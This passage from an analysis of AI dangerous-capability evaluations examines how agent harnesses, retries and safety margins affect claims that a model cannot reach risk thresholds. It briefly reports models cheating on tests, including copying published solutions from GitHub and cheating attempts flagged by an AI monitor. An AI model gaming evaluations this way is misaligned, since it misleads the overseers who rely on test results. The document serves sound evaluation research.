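A tester should also do the calculation with two attempts in B, since B may be the better harness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, already reports coverage. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls this pass@k when a model gets k attempts at each task. A tester should therefore compare the result of one attempt in each of two harnesses with pass@2 in one of them.

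Repeated attempts can also show that a particular task depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 failed the web-server task in all five attempts with plain Codex and passed it in all five with StateM. If the harness made no difference, the five passes would all fall under one harness only about once in 126 cases. Qin and colleagues chose this task as an example from a set of 89, which weakens the calculation, but a harness effect is plausible because StateM forced the model to test its server.

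The right measure depends on whether a user can try again after a failure. If someone trying to break into a network can see that an attempt has failed and start again in another harness, the relevant measure is the set of tasks solved in any harness. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the attacker has to pick one harness in advance, and the highest total from a single harness is a better guide.

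This distinction came up when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and calculated a time horizon for a hypothetical composite agent that did as well on each task as the best agent METR had tried on it. The composite reached about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the model itself. METR used the figure only to check how long a horizon its tasks could measure. It warned that the composite takes the result of whichever agent was luckiest on each task, and it doubted that anyone could build an agent close to that level with one attempt per task.

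### One good harness with periodic checks

Testers have three main ways to justify a value for d. They can keep one good harness and occasionally compare it with others, take the best result from several harnesses, or add a safety margin to the best result they have seen. METR has used or recommended all three. Shared guidance is limited. For example, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves harness design for agent tests to other publications, including METR's protocol and one from NIST.

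The evidence for relying on a single harness comes from past comparisons. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for the two shipped agents, and its author infers that the difference probably isn't huge for other recent models either. METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 and seen no major improvement. It expects to continue making the comparison as new models appear.

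A fixed harness is cheaper and makes models from different years easier to compare. For this reason, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress with a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, though it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, recent models pass so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

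That is a sensible way to measure a trend, because a roughly constant error has little effect on a growth rate. It would be a poor basis for claiming that a model can't do something, and AISI doesn't use it that way. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks on company networks, and performance would probably still improve with more.

METR's position is weakest where it generalizes from the models it checked to the ones it didn't. In a footnote to its comparison, METR reports preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Using one harness therefore already means choosing between these two, and the better choice depends on the model.

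Another reason for caution comes from Starace, who ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of the two levels he used, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 14 points for Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding attempts hit by a software fault raised the Opus gap to 28 points. Before collecting data, Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from the more structured harnesses.

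The effect of harness design is probably smaller than 28 points. The ReAct harness had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from browsing. The software fault mainly affected the other two harnesses, and if it was more common on difficult questions, excluding the affected attempts would have inflated their scores. But a tester who checked only GPT-5.5 and assumed a similar gap for Opus would have been wrong even on the lower figure.

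Periodic checks therefore justify a small d for the models they test and, more weakly, for closely related models. If a model scores just below a threshold that triggers safeguards, the tester has good reason to run the comparison again on that model.

### The best of several harnesses

In the elicitation guidelines published with its protocol, METR (2024) advises testers who have several versions of a harness to use the one that performs best. Testers can run every version, or run a few and explain why they expect those to do best. At a minimum, the harness should let the model reason step by step, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window.

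METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are below the frontier, includes a similar promise. Developers that use agent benchmarks commit to trying multiple harnesses so that they don't underestimate their models. The template combines this with conservative thresholds. It shows what METR thinks these developers should promise, which may differ from what they do.

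It would also be reasonable to require the developer's own shipped agent as one of the harnesses. If anyone can cross the threshold with a product the developer distributes, a claim that capable users can't do so is false. This rule would catch the mistake with GPT-5.5. The shipped agent wouldn't be enough alone, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Gemini CLI than in Terminus 2. Even testing with both kinds of harness can miss a higher score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores below 80% in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, but Anthropic reports 82.7% for it in mini-SWE-agent.

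The highest score across harnesses may reflect luck or leaked answers rather than the model's capability. Before Dan and colleagues blocked network access, a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, 114 of those passes disappeared, about 16 points on the 731 tasks in the set at that stage. Some harnesses also run web search outside the sandbox, so cutting off the sandbox's connection doesn't stop those searches. A tester who missed this could attribute a large gain from copying to the harness.

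Rerunning the winning harness corrects for luck, but testers need to read the transcripts to find leaked answers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation warns that spot-checks may miss rare cheating and recommends AI tools that help people review more transcripts.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on how it scored cheating. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. In a more generous calculation, METR counted the cheating as success and dropped seven faulty tasks, which raised the estimate to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered that far from concerning.

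This is a good way to handle the objection, because an overestimate is the safer error for an inability claim. If the model stays below the threshold even when every suspicious pass counts, nobody needs to settle which passes were honest. If it doesn't, the tester has to sort them out or accept the risk of a false alarm. (For a claim that a model *can* do something, the safer error is the opposite one, and suspicious passes should count as failures.)

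### Why a tester doesn't need to try every harness

However many harnesses a tester runs, someone can write another. METR's guidelines partly avoid this problem by having the tester study the failures in one good harness and ask which of them a better harness could easily fix. The tester first works on a set of practice tasks and then runs the final test on different ones. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

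| Failure | METR's example | What the tester does in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits without checking its answer, despite having plenty of tokens left | Fixes the fault and reruns the task, or counts it as a pass |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or lets it stand after trying a general fix on the practice tasks |
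| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Lets it stand after a serious attempt to fix such failures on the practice tasks |

GPT-5.5's failures on the web-server task in plain Codex look spurious on this scheme, because only a proper test of the finished server was missing. A tester who followed the guidelines might have counted the task as within the model's ability without inventing StateM.

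The same method gives a rough estimate of d for the 80% threshold. In Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 passed 348 of 445 attempts and needed 356 to reach 80%. If a reader of the 97 failed transcripts judged eight of them spurious, the claim that GPT-5.5 can't reach 80% would no longer hold. GPT-5.5's actual score in Codex CLI corresponds to 23 more passes than its score in Terminus 2.

METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses. When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. The category of real failures also includes cases where a better harness would help but would take a lot of work to build. The method therefore estimates what moderate effort could add, and gives little information about what a determined team with months to spend, such as the makers of ForgeCode, could add.

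At the end, METR wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. It suggests checking such declarations afterwards by having another team try to improve it.

Testers can also narrow the claim by stating whose abilities it covers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is designed to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, but it also covers how malicious users differ in technical skill, specialist knowledge and access to computing power. A criminal who downloads a public harness and a well-funded team that builds its own have different ceilings with the same model. AISI's checklist is similar to METR's guidelines in that it includes finding and fixing "egregious failures" and trying every prompting technique that might help.

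Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a related approach, in which a developer uses testers who are at least as dangerous as the people it worries about. If these testers can't cause harm with the model, the people they stand in for presumably can't either. But harnesses and training methods improve, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find testers to represent the entire machine-learning research community. It proposes forecasting and monitoring those improvements.

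An inability claim on these terms covers a stated group of users for a limited time. This may be acceptable for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, since the developer can add safeguards if someone publishes a much better harness. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take them back, so the claim has to hold for harnesses that nobody has written yet.

### Adding a safety margin

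METR's 2024 protocol makes d an explicit number. The tester measures the model, raises the score to allow for further elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold.

To find out how large the allowance should be, METR (2024) ran increasingly elaborate agents on 195 tasks, using several versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's further training of the base model raised the pass rate from about 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts and more tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

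An 8-point allowance would correctly raise GPT-5.5's Terminus 2 score from 78.2% to 86.2%. It would be far too small for GPT-5.4, which scored 22.5 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex CLI, mostly because of the time limit. A margin of this size can cover modest improvements to a sound test, but it can't make up for a tight time limit or a broken tool. Similarly, in METR's own experiment, two public harnesses did noticeably worse than its simplest agent with the same model.

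A margin in percentage points also means different things on different tests. METR's protocol tries to avoid this by converting results to a time horizon. It sorts tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level before, and starting at one to four minutes. The tester averages the success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get L. The horizon in hours is then

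H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a better harness raised the 50% to 70% and the 10% to 30%, the average success rate across the seven levels would rise by less than 6 points, but the horizon would rise to 3 hours. A developer that wants room for such an improvement needs a threshold at least 1.74 times the measured horizon.

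METR used a much larger allowance with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected that OpenAI's models might reach a horizon of about 13 hours within six months, and judged that most reasonable projections stayed below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks in question. The allowance is about seven times the measured horizon, but METR intended it mainly to cover better models, and any gain from a better harness would use up part of it.

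METR based this judgement partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR didn't verify this independently. Such assurances are useful because the developer has usually spent more time on its model than any outside tester, but a developer that wants to release a model has little incentive to look for harnesses whose results would delay the release.

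METR's argument for low risk also relied on agents tending to do worse in messy real-world settings than on its tasks. That makes the benchmark score a rough upper bound on practical ability and leaves more room for error in d. This is a fair point about ordinary work, but it is less reassuring about an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success.

### Margins from coding tests and dangerous tasks

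A margin measured on coding tasks may be too small for dangerous ones. METR raised this possibility in its 2024 experiment because developers have already trained their models heavily for ordinary work and may have left more room for easy improvement on other tasks. Models are also more likely to refuse dangerous tasks. METR counts refusals on ethical grounds as spurious failures, because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. The effect of removing them can't be estimated from a coding benchmark with few refusals.

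Even within one benchmark, a margin may not carry over from easier questions to harder ones. With the faulty attempts excluded, Opus 4.7's spread in Starace's results was 3 points on the easier questions and 28 on the harder ones. AISI also says that current elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks.

Some evidence suggests that gains can be similar in different fields. AISI found that larger token budgets raised performance by about 25% on coding benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, but this finding concerns budgets, not harness design. AISI says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's in its cyber tests, and it wants more testing before anyone applies the results to other fields.

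It is safer to measure the margin on the dangerous tasks themselves. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 cyber tasks in the tester's usual harness. The tester runs the 80 failures once more in that harness and once in a different one, with the same limits. If the repeat solves 6 and the other harness solves 14, the other harness adds about 8 tasks, or 4 percentage points, beyond what another attempt would give. This doesn't measure what a third harness might add, but it gives the tester a figure from the right kind of task and 80 failed transcripts to read.
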